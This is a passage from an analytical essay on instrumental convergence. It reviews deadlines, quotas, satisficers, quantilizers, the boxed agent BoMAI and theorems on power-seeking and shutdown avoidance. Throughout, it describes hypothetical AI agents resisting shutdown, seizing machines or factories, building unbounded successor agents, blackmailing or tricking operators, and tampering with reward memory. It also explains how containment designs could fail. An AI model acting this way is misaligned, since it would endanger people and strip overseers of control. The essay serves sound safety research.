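In Gallow's milk example, the agent's goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible. This discourages it from hoarding resources before the delivery, but afterwards it has time to check whether it really brought milk. If it finds that it brought cream instead, it can still go back, since late milk is better than none. Suppose the milk loses half its value with every ten minutes of delay. If checking and making a second trip take an hour in total, the late delivery is worth at most 1/64 as much as a prompt one. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, the agent can expect to gain at most 0.0016% of the original value. That is too little to justify any serious risk to the milk, but if you have already drunk it, the agent may lose nothing by pursuing even this small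 gain.

A fixed deadline is better, because nothing the agent does after ten past ten can affect whether the milk arrived by then, so it has no reason to check its work. Strictly, Bostrom's argument still applies, because the agent's clock might be wrong. If nothing after the deadline matters to the agent, it might as well act on the small chance that the deadline hasn't passed. But the clock is probably wrong by minutes at most. That could justify a quick second look in the fridge, whereas a project that takes years would make sense only if the clock might be wrong by years.

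The greater danger comes before the deadline. An agent that finishes early can spend the remaining time checking its work, and a fast one may still have time to seize other machines before the deadline. A deadline also makes the agent indifferent to everything that happens afterwards. It could borrow money that it will never repay, or run the factory's machines until they break. It could build a helper that has no deadline and leave it running. A punishment that comes after the deadline would not deter it.

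A yearly quota gives the agent a good reason not to check its count endlessly, because doing so could endanger future quotas. Suppose it must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it turned the Earth into computers to check this year's count, it might provoke people into destroying it, or cause a disaster that ruined next year's production. Either seems more likely than a mistake that survived thousands of recounts. If the agent expects to meet its quota for 50 more years and values each year equally, it should accept only about a 0.002% risk of losing them all to raise its certainty about one year's quota from 99.9% to 99.99%.

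A yearly quota gives the agent less reason to recount its paperclips, but it is a much weaker argument against seeking power, because power can protect future quotas as well as verify past ones. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the factory's owners close it for good before the agent meets the quota. Over 50 years, the agent can expect to meet only about 39 quotas. If taking control of the factory would remove this risk, the agent should try it as long as the chance of failing and losing everything is below about 22%. The quota limits how many paperclips the agent wants each year, but not how many years it wants to keep making them, so the agent gains Bostrom's original reason for self-preservation.

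One remedy is to make later periods count for much less. Bostrom describes an AI that wants a series of secret codes, which its operators release one at a time. The first code gives it 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose it has more than a 99% chance of getting the next code if it cooperates, but at most a 98% chance if it rebels. Cooperation then has an expected utility of more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next code alone. Rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.98, even if it could bring the AI every later code, assuming that an AI that loses this code gets no others. The AI should therefore cooperate. Bostrom worries, however, that the AI may not trust its operators to keep releasing the codes. If it thinks they might break their promise or lose the codes, seizing them could be the safer option.

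He also describes a stranger way a modest goal could restrain an AI. Suppose the AI suspects that it is living in a computer simulation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it may ignore this possibility, since it could make far more of them in a real universe. But if it wants only 45 virtual paperclips, it could get them all inside a simulation. It then has to consider how the people running the simulation might respond to its behaviour, and it may cooperate because it expects them to reward cooperation. It would be rash to rely on this, because it depends on the AI taking the possibility seriously and on its guess about what those people would reward.

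### Limiting the effort instead of the goal

If an agent will try too hard to achieve even a modest goal, a designer could instead limit how hard it tries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested restricting the computation, space and energy the AI could use to make its ten paperclips, and letting it settle for 89% to 95% certainty. The last idea is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

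One of the two ways to define a limited goal doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it makes at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and maximizes its expected utility. Having more than ten paperclips gives it no extra utility, but it can always raise its expected utility by becoming more certain that it has made ten, so it keeps checking excessively, like the broom.

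The other way is to set a threshold for expected utility itself. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This meets its target, so it has no reason to make more paperclips or to count them again.

But the threshold doesn't tell the agent which acceptable plan to choose. This agent would accept either 20 paperclips for certain or a 90% chance of a trillion. Bostrom raises the same problem for an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. We would like that plan to be building a single factory, but if the first plan the AI considers is to take over the world to make success as likely as possible, that plan also meets the threshold.

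Armstrong adds that an easy way for a self-modifying agent to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function should do at least as well as a satisficer, so if some strategy would reach the target, a maximizer could carry it out too. The word "want" in his title is a little strong, since a satisficer has no preference among plans that are good enough and no reason to change once it is content. The title of his 2015 post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (listed on the LessWrong page *Satisficer*), describes the problem better, because satisficing permits a takeover but doesn't require one.

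The agent could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximizer to do the work. Imagine an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips in a bin but dislikes effort, so that every thought and action slightly lowers its utility. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it might rent a server, copy its own program there and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to protect the paperclips, with little effort from the original. Sceptics object that this adds one speculation to another, and it does assume that the AI can copy itself and doesn't mind effort by its copies. But delegation is an ordinary way to save effort, so a designer who relies on laziness has to make sure that the agent also dislikes effort by anything it sets to work.

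### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a method that avoids some of these problems by choosing partly at random. A quantilizer starts with a set of possible plans and a probability for each, such as how likely a human worker would be to choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what the worker might do. If q is 100%, it imitates the worker, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

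A quantilizer limits how much more likely a dangerous plan can become. Keeping the top 1% makes each remaining plan at most 100 times as likely as before. So if a human worker would choose a catastrophic plan one time in a million, the quantilizer would choose one at most one time in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the utility function ranks every catastrophic plan at the top. It also applies to plans to build a maximizer, which a satisficer might choose freely.

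A one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe per decision is still too high if the machine makes many decisions. Over ten thousand independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. The guarantee also depends on the original probabilities, so it is only as good as the workers the machine learns from.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee weakens as tasks get harder. If only one human plan in a billion would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the quantilizer is unlikely to find such a plan unless q is about one in a billion. A catastrophic plan could then become up to a billion times as likely, so the guarantee offers no real protection. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people can already do fairly well, where extra resources add little anyway.

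### An agent that cares only about the current episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter took a different approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They tried to make power outside a room useless to their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and presented the agent as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A series of these exchanges makes up an episode, and BoMAI tries only to maximize its total reward for the current episode. If the operator leaves early, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step receives a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the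 episode are fixed. So even if it could persuade the operator to seize a data centre, doing so would not increase its reward.

This is a stronger protection than an ordinary deadline. An agent with an hour to make paperclips might break into other machines in the first ten minutes and use them for the remaining fifty. BoMAI can't do this, because no information leaves the room during the hour.

But BoMAI also has to believe that outside power is useless, and it starts without knowing how the world works. At first, it often hands control to a human mentor for a whole episode, especially when it expects to learn a lot by watching, but it does this less as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that its predictions about its own and the mentor's behaviour eventually become accurate, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

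BoMAI could predict accurately and still be unsafe, because it could come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the reward the operator gave. It might then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the stored number. If no one has ever tampered with the memory, the stored number has always matched the reward given, so all the evidence fits both beliefs about the reward.

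To favour the harmless belief, Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that covers only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks how the operator's later actions outside could affect the stored rewards. They prove that a severe enough penalty makes it almost certain that BoMAI will eventually use only models in which outside events it causes can't affect its current rewards.

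The proof depends on several assumptions. The models that BoMAI considers must include the true description of the world, which makes the agent impossible to run in practice because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The proof also assumes that no one tampers with the computer, that the room blocks all information, and that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As some evidence for the last assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that among game-playing programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. Researchers can therefore test the idea, but this result is far from showing that the assumption holds for a model of the whole world.

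The result also applies only in the long run, so Cohen and colleagues have no proof that BoMAI is safe while it is still learning. They expect it to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, since the mentor could teach it this directly, but the argument is informal, and a mistake might matter most during this period.

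Even a fully trained BoMAI would seek influence inside the room. The operator rewards it for being convincing, so it has a reason to give correct answers only as far as the operator can recognize them. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable because people could discover a bad answer and try again, perhaps by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best arguments against its earlier proposal. More seriously, BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator could defeat this blackmail by leaving the room and doing nothing.

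That reply works if the operator recognizes the threat, but people would build such a machine to use its answers. BoMAI has no incentive either to cause or to avoid harm from a drug design or an engineering plan, as long as the operator approves the answer before the door opens. The design also suits only tasks that someone can judge inside a sealed room, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, and not errands such as fetching a quart of milk.

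## Do most possible goals favour keeping options open?

Whether power helps an agent depends on its goal, as the quart of milk and the hard proof show. A designer who doesn't know exactly which goal an agent will end up with can still make a prediction by counting how many of its possible goals favour a particular act. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at a machine learning conference in 2021, puts this idea into mathematical form and proves that in many simple worlds most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

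### A robot in a corridor

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one. Each action leads to a new state, either with certainty or with some probability. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

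The agent may care less about later rewards. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step the agent has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes in one step and 8.1 in two. An agent with γ close to 0 cares about little except the next state. When γ is 1, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so a state it only passes through doesn't matter.

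Imagine a robot in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters room A. If it goes right, it reaches a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. Once it enters any of the four rooms, it can never leave. Suppose its goal gives the rooms rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. A perfectly patient robot goes to the room worth 10, because it spends at most one step in the hall and the rest of time in the room.

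Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well the agent could do on average if it had each of those goals in turn. For a state s, the formula is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step.

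Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In room A, the robot gets whatever reward the room gives, which is 1/2 on average, so its power there is 1/2. In the hall, it can choose the best of three rooms, which gives 3/4 on average, so its power there is 3/4. Going right therefore leads to more power. Power in this sense is only how well placed the robot is to get reward, and the definition doesn't refer to money, weapons or control over anyone else.

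### What "most goals" means

The power calculation required an assumption about how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues avoid depending on one such assumption by taking a reward function and counting the ways to reassign its numbers among the states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four rooms. Room A gets the 10 in six of them, so going left is best for a quarter of these goals and going right for the other three quarters. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

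We can also see this by swapping rewards. If going left is best for a goal, swapping A's reward with B's produces a goal for which going right is best. No two goals produce the same one under this swap. Swapping A's reward with C's or D's instead gives two more goals for which going right is best.

The general proof also matches goals in this way. It applies when the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, meaning that renaming the states could make everything available on the left also available on the right. Formally, "most" goals favour the right if, for every reward function, at least as many of its reassignments favour the right as favour the left. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because an even split would qualify, but Turner and colleagues also give conditions that rule out an even split.

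The result for the corridor depends on the robot's patience, which is set by the discount factor γ. Suppose A gives a reward of 8, the best room off the hall gives 10, and the hall itself gives 0. On a per-step scale, going left is worth 8 and going right is worth 10γ. The robot goes right if γ is 0.9, because 9 is more than 8, but left if γ is 0.5. A robot that looks only one step ahead compares A with the hall, and if each is equally likely to give the higher reward, having three rooms off the hall is no longer an advantage. A goal that matters only for a short time may therefore give an agent no reason to keep its options open.

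### One narrow goal among many

Now suppose that the robot's goal is to be in room A, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Going left achieves this goal, and going right makes it impossible. The count is still three to one in favour of going right, because the reward could have been in B, C or D, but those would have been different goals, so this robot has no reason to go right. Anyone who knows that it wants to be in room A should predict that it will go left.

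The definition of power has the same feature. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent is certain to want one particular end state, that state gives the agent the greatest possible power, even if the agent can never leave. So when they call an inescapable state less powerful, they are averaging over goals that the agent might not have.

Many narrow goals are easier to satisfy than this one, because several outcomes would do. An agent that has to buy a quart of milk can buy it in any of several shops. Suppose the robot's goal counts some of the four rooms as complete successes and the others as failures. For each number of successful rooms, we can count the goals again:

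| Rooms that satisfy the goal | Robot must go right | Either way works | Robot must go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 4 goals | None | 1 of 4 goals |
| Two | 3 of 6 goals | 3 of 6 goals | None |
| Three | 1 of 4 goals | 3 of 4 goals | None |

The easier a goal is to satisfy, the less often it gives the robot a reason to keep its options open. If three of the four rooms would do, three quarters of the possible goals leave the robot indifferent. It might still go right if the doors sometimes jam, since it could then try another room, but this advantage is small if they rarely do.

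This robot also knows for certain when it has reached a successful room, because the model assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the world. The problem of an agent endlessly checking that its cauldron is full therefore can't arise. An agent that couldn't be sure where it was might have a further reason to keep its options open, but the theorems don't cover that case.

### Shutdown and the resources of others

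The shutdown result extends the corridor example. Suppose that switching the agent off puts it in a state it can never leave, and that if left on, it could stay in any of at least two other states. For most reward functions, at least one of those states has a higher reward than the shutdown state, so an agent that maximizes its average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies if a ghost catches them. If the rules stay the same but the rewards vary, most goals favour avoiding the ghost, because dying immediately cuts Pac-Man off from thousands of other outcomes.

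Shutdown differs from an ordinary state because the agent can't leave it. Most goals don't favour staying forever in one exact spot in the middle of a room, but a robot may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere. The same reasoning suggests that a robot would usually avoid immediately breaking a vase, since it could no longer do anything that required an intact one. Keeping options open can therefore make an agent more careful as well as harder to stop.

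An action that gives an agent more power is also not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with three final states. One action leads to a place from which the agent can still reach all three, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first place gives the agent a power of 3/4 and the second gives it 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of the goals, because for those goals the first is only a detour. Even a patient agent can therefore have good reason to choose a more direct route that gives it less power.

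Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they suggest that controlling an environment might involve monopolizing its resources. They don't prove this, and their model contains only one decision-maker. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would disempower others. They also caution that real agents rarely have optimal policies or see the whole state of the world, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney adds that results relying on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

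### Agents that make imperfect decisions

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the counting argument needs only a "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one that people can redirect by changing its settings, such as the rewards it receives. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an agent that always makes the best possible choice, which no one can build for a complicated world.

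In their simplified Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A utility maximizer chooses death in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four. A procedure that ignores the utilities and picks an outcome at random also gets a fruit two times in three. A third procedure has a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the setting is 1, so it chooses a fruit under five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no change of settings would make it choose a fruit.

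The theorem also gives a minimum size for the majority. If every setting that leads to a smaller set of outcomes has n distinct partners that lead to a larger set, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the corridor, n is 3, but it would be a million in a world with a million other rooms.

Turner has said that the results extend to some satisficers and to quantilizers that begin with an equal probability for every plan. In the corridor, for example, a satisficer that chooses at random among the rooms that are good enough chooses A only a quarter of the time, across all the ways of assigning the rewards. Quantilizers that imitate a human worker are different, because they start with a strong preference for the plans a person would choose.

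The result depends on what the settings reward. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every move except down kills the player. If the agent cares only about which of the five moves it makes, four fifths of the possible goals favour a move other than down. If it cares about which room it ends up in, most goals favour moving down. The game is the same in both cases, so we can't predict the agent's behaviour by counting goals unless we know what sort of thing the goals are about.

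Better learning algorithms may be more retargetable. Changing which items are rewarded won't get DQN, an older algorithm, out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. A better algorithm that can explore the nearby rooms will stay for a key if keys have the higher reward and leave for a sword if swords do. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that improved training methods will be able to direct agents toward outcomes that require power. This seems likely for systems that people want to use for many tasks. Unlike a device that can do only one thing, a general agent with a narrow instruction might be retargetable, because the same training could have given it a different goal.

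### What training leaves undecided

Because designers don't choose goals at random, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked what happens if training rules out some goals but not others. They considered all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. Their example was CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. Its training was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

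Suppose a trained agent reaches a new situation in which it can accept shutdown or continue. During training, it never encountered the off state or any of the states it could now reach by continuing, so we can rearrange the rewards of those states without changing its past behaviour. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 once, while another state gives 0.1 per visit and the agent can visit it the equivalent of ten times after discounting. Continuing to that state is worth 1, so the agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, continuing is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 0.1, so the agent continues.

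If the agent can return repeatedly to n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n rearranged goals that favour continuing. Leaving aside ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine. This connects the earlier counting argument more clearly to real training, because training could have produced any of the rearranged goals without anyone noticing a difference.

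But the conclusion depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from the goals compatible with the training rewards. The agent must be patient, the world must be finite, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state from training. No state can have a negative reward, which excludes, for example, a robot that dislikes effort and so might prefer to switch off as soon as it has finished its task.

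The assumption of randomness is the hardest to accept. In CoinRun, the agent learned a simple alternative goal that fitted the layout of the levels, rather than arbitrary values for every place it hadn't seen. Designers could also let an agent experience shutdown during training. The rewards for the off state would then no longer be free to vary, so the proof would not apply as it stands. The agent might learn to accept shutdown in familiar settings and still resist it in new ones, but to predict that, we would need to know how it generalizes from its training.

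### From shutdown to disempowerment

Thorstad raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI threatens humanity. The first is that they support the wrong premise, because an AI that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily engaged in what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. People usually bring up shutdown avoidance later in the argument, to answer the claim that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI.

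The word "power" can obscure this gap. An agent might seek power in the theorems' sense by putting itself in a good position to save the whales or drink green tea. It could also keep its options open without destroying everyone else's. Thorstad, following Gallow, suggests that an agent might have fewer options without people, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

A defender of the theorems could reply that avoiding shutdown is enough to start a conflict, as with the chess robot and its roboticist. This is plausible when the agent has no easier way to stay on. But an agent that can avoid shutdown by doing its job well doesn't need to disable its owners, and trying to might make them switch it off. The theorem compares staying on with being off. To predict a takeover, we have to compare different ways of staying on, including their risks, using the same kind of calculation as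 for any other detour.

### A shutdown state with many rooms

Thorstad's second objection is that designers might easily fix the problem. Suppose they replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the agent could reach only three end states by staying outside, then, counting each state separately, a patient agent's best outcome is in Dreamland for 97% of the possible goals. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should now enter Dreamland.

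Either this works, and the danger has a simple remedy, or it fails because a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer but points out that it undermines the original argument. If 97 inescapable states can be roughly as attractive as one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

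The best reply is to count only the differences an agent is likely to care about. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any of the dream states, so adding more dream states doesn't make Dreamland more attractive to it. Outside, it can make different numbers of paperclips, and it cares about those differences. Turner and Tadepalli already count somewhat like this when they reward agents for keys and swords instead of for every possible arrangement of the screen. On this view, Dreamland fails as a remedy for the same reason that shutdown is unattractive to a paperclip maximizer.

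This reply preserves the prediction for some goals, but the prediction no longer follows from counting states alone. The reply also changes what we should expect from an agent sent to deliver a parcel. The world continues after the agent is switched off, so being off with the parcel delivered is a different outcome from being off with the parcel still in the next room. If the agent cares only about where the parcel is, it has a reason to resist shutdown before the delivery. Once it is sure that the parcel will stay where it should be, it no longer has that reason. A model with only one off state can't represent this difference.

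### Goals that an agent might have had

The third objection is that the count doesn't show what any actual agent is likely to do. An agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the two values, he would rob her. If we also added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But this wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning, not from a random draw.

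Thorstad (2024) makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI, even though we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some assignments of reward are more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

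A defender can add that the count describes our uncertainty about what an agent wants, and this is sometimes a reasonable way to use it. Suppose training has a 90% chance of producing an agent that accepts shutdown as intended, and a 10% chance of producing one with a random goal. If avoiding shutdown leaves three other outcomes open, and three quarters of random goals therefore favour avoiding it, the chance of getting an agent with such a goal is 7.5%. With a thousand other outcomes, the chance rises to just under 10%, but it can't exceed 10%. The number of bad goals matters only to the extent that training fails, and we can't learn from the theorems how often that happens.

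The example still favours the theorems because it assumes a random goal, and a failed training run wouldn't produce a completely random one. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by leaving out every goal that conflicts with the agent's behaviour in training, but they treat the rest as equally likely. Evidence about how agents generalize would be more useful than a larger count of goals.

### What Turner now thinks

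Turner has since become more critical of his first paper. In an online discussion, a sceptic told him that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying it would mislead people about real systems. Turner answered that researchers should understand the ideal case first, as a physicist might start by treating a cow as a sphere. He later wrote that the sceptic had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring the advice had made his work much less useful.

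He also thinks the first paper was wrong to treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal. As Turner and Tadepalli explain in a note, many training methods use reward to adjust the network that chooses the agent's actions. This changes how the agent behaves, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to maximize reward in new situations. So proving that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show that most trained agents will want to avoid it.

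Turner hasn't abandoned the theorems altogether. He thinks the work on retargetability has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training. He also still considers the results informative about agents that choose actions according to how many diamonds or paperclips would result. The best-known stories about narrow goals describe agents like this, so the theorems are relevant to real systems only if training produces agents that choose this way.

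## Do most possible goals favour seeking power?

The theorems about keeping options open apply to agents that earn a reward in each state they visit. Gallow drops this assumption, and so does Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Both ask what an ideally rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goal. Gallow finds no support for most of Bostrom's list, while Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. They differ partly because Gallow's agent can care about everything it does on the way to a result, while Tarsney's cares only about the result.

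### A goal picked at random

Gallow starts from complete histories of the world, which include whatever the agent does. A goal gives each history a utility. Since we know nothing about the goal, he treats the utilities as random numbers and makes three assumptions about them. Every history has the same utility on average. Each history's utility is as likely to be above this average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Knowing one history's utility doesn't help us predict any other's.

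He calls an act convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent with a random goal has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts. With ten acts, a 12% chance would be enough.

Gallow proves that a single choice between two acts involves no bias towards seeking power. Suppose some goal favours seizing a data centre over leaving it alone. If we flip each history's utility around the average, so that 3 points above becomes 3 points below, we get an equally likely goal that favours leaving the data centre alone by the same margin. An agent with a random goal is therefore equally likely to prefer either act.

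With three or more acts, some can be more likely choices than others. But in a single decision, no act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best, because the best act has to beat every rival and each act has only a 50% chance of beating any particular one. Gallow also proves that every act has at least a 25% chance of being the best in a choice among three and at least a 12.5% chance in a choice among four.

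### The biases Gallow finds

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose between three acts. One leads to a known history, and each of the others leads to one of two other histories, decided by a fair coin toss. If the histories' utilities follow the same bell curve, the predictable act is best for about 37% of goals and each coin toss for about 32%.

The difference arises because the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two random numbers, and a high number often goes with a lower one. For an act that leads to different histories with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the spread of its possible expected utilities is proportional to

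√(p1² + p2² + …).

The spread is 1 for the predictable act and about 0.71 for a coin toss. The best of several acts tends to be one with an extreme value, so the predictable act's wider spread makes it the most likely of the three to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst.

Gallow doubts that this bias leads agents to seek power. An agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent, or what a new technology will do, so improving itself or developing technology may leave more to chance. Eliminating humanity might make later history more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded.

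Another bias is towards keeping one's goals. In the smallest example, an agent chooses between two prizes, a and b. It can keep its present goals and then choose, or first adopt new goals that will make it choose a. This leaves three possible histories: it keeps its goals and takes a, keeps them and takes b, or changes them and takes a. If the utilities of all three histories come from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three involve keeping its goals, so the agent keeps them with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 without a bias. Gallow claims only that the probability is above 1/2, which remains true if some utilities vary more widely than others.

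This supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity, at least in simple cases. But the agent in this example judges the change by its current goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days, and each day the agent can either wait or take the prize and end the game. If each prize is equally likely to be the best, waiting on the first day is the right choice for 80% of goals. With a hundred prizes, it is the right choice for 99%. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that choose a complete plan and stick to it and in agents that decide again at each step, taking into account what they expect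 to choose later, though its strength may differ between the two.

An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also put its survival at risk. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with a random goal is much more likely to play.

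This result depends on giving a separate random utility to each possible number of rounds. An agent that wants to make paperclips doesn't care how many rounds it has played, and it can't make any more if it dies, so it would take the safe option. The example counts against a general bias towards survival, but it doesn't show that agents with recognizable goals would risk death.

Of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resource acquisition, which leaves only goal preservation. He also warns that a small bias towards acts that harm humanity would not make such acts likely. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

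### Would longer plans make power more useful?

A reader of an early draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow, 2023) objected that its models left out the main reason for seeking power, which is to be in a better position later. The reader proposed a world described by a thousand numbers, which an agent has a million steps to change. The agent can use early steps to gain technology, resources or greater intelligence, which give it more control over the numbers. The reader expected the vast majority of random goals about this world to favour gaining control first.

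Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in this case. If power gives an agent more choices later, more plans begin by seeking it, which makes seeking power more likely. But these plans may also have less predictable results, which makes seeking power less likely. He was confident only that, given any two complete plans, an agent with a random goal is equally likely to prefer either one.

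The reader answered that this doesn't settle which first step the agent will take. A simpler example shows why. Imagine an agent that has three moves and cares only about where a dial ends up. The dial starts at 0, and each move can turn it up to one unit in either direction. The agent can instead spend its first move on an upgrade that lets each of the other two turn the dial up to ten units. The agent can reach any position from −3 to 3 without the upgrade, and any position from −20 to 20 with it. If its target is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger range, it needs the upgrade for 85% of targets and can reach the rest with or without it.

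Every position in that range is an equally likely target, so no complete plan has an advantage over one that ends somewhere else. But reaching most targets requires starting with the upgrade. Gallow's result about pairs of complete plans is therefore compatible with strong convergence on a first step. His own five-prize game has the same feature.

But the agent in the dial example is so likely to choose the upgrade because it cares only about the dial's final position. In Gallow's model, it could also care about how the dial got there. If its utility for each history were unrelated to its utility for the others, it would be as likely to dislike using the upgrade as to like it. Choosing the upgrade would then be more likely than another first move only if it led to more possible histories or more predictable ones, so being able to turn the dial further would not be enough.

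Some critics think it is unrealistic to assume that the utilities of different histories are unrelated. Under this assumption, an agent that loves a history with a million paperclips is as likely as not to rate a history with a million and one below average. An agent with a goal we could describe would usually value similar histories similarly. Gallow answered that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who rejects it should propose another. This is a fair demand, since any claim about what most goals favour requires some way of counting them.

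### Power as a wider range of results

Tarsney assumes less about how likely each goal is. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of a finite number of outcomes, and its goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes produces an equally likely goal, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He doesn't rule out any range of utilities in advance and, unlike Gallow, doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

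He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two situations. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every probability distribution over goals that meets his conditions.

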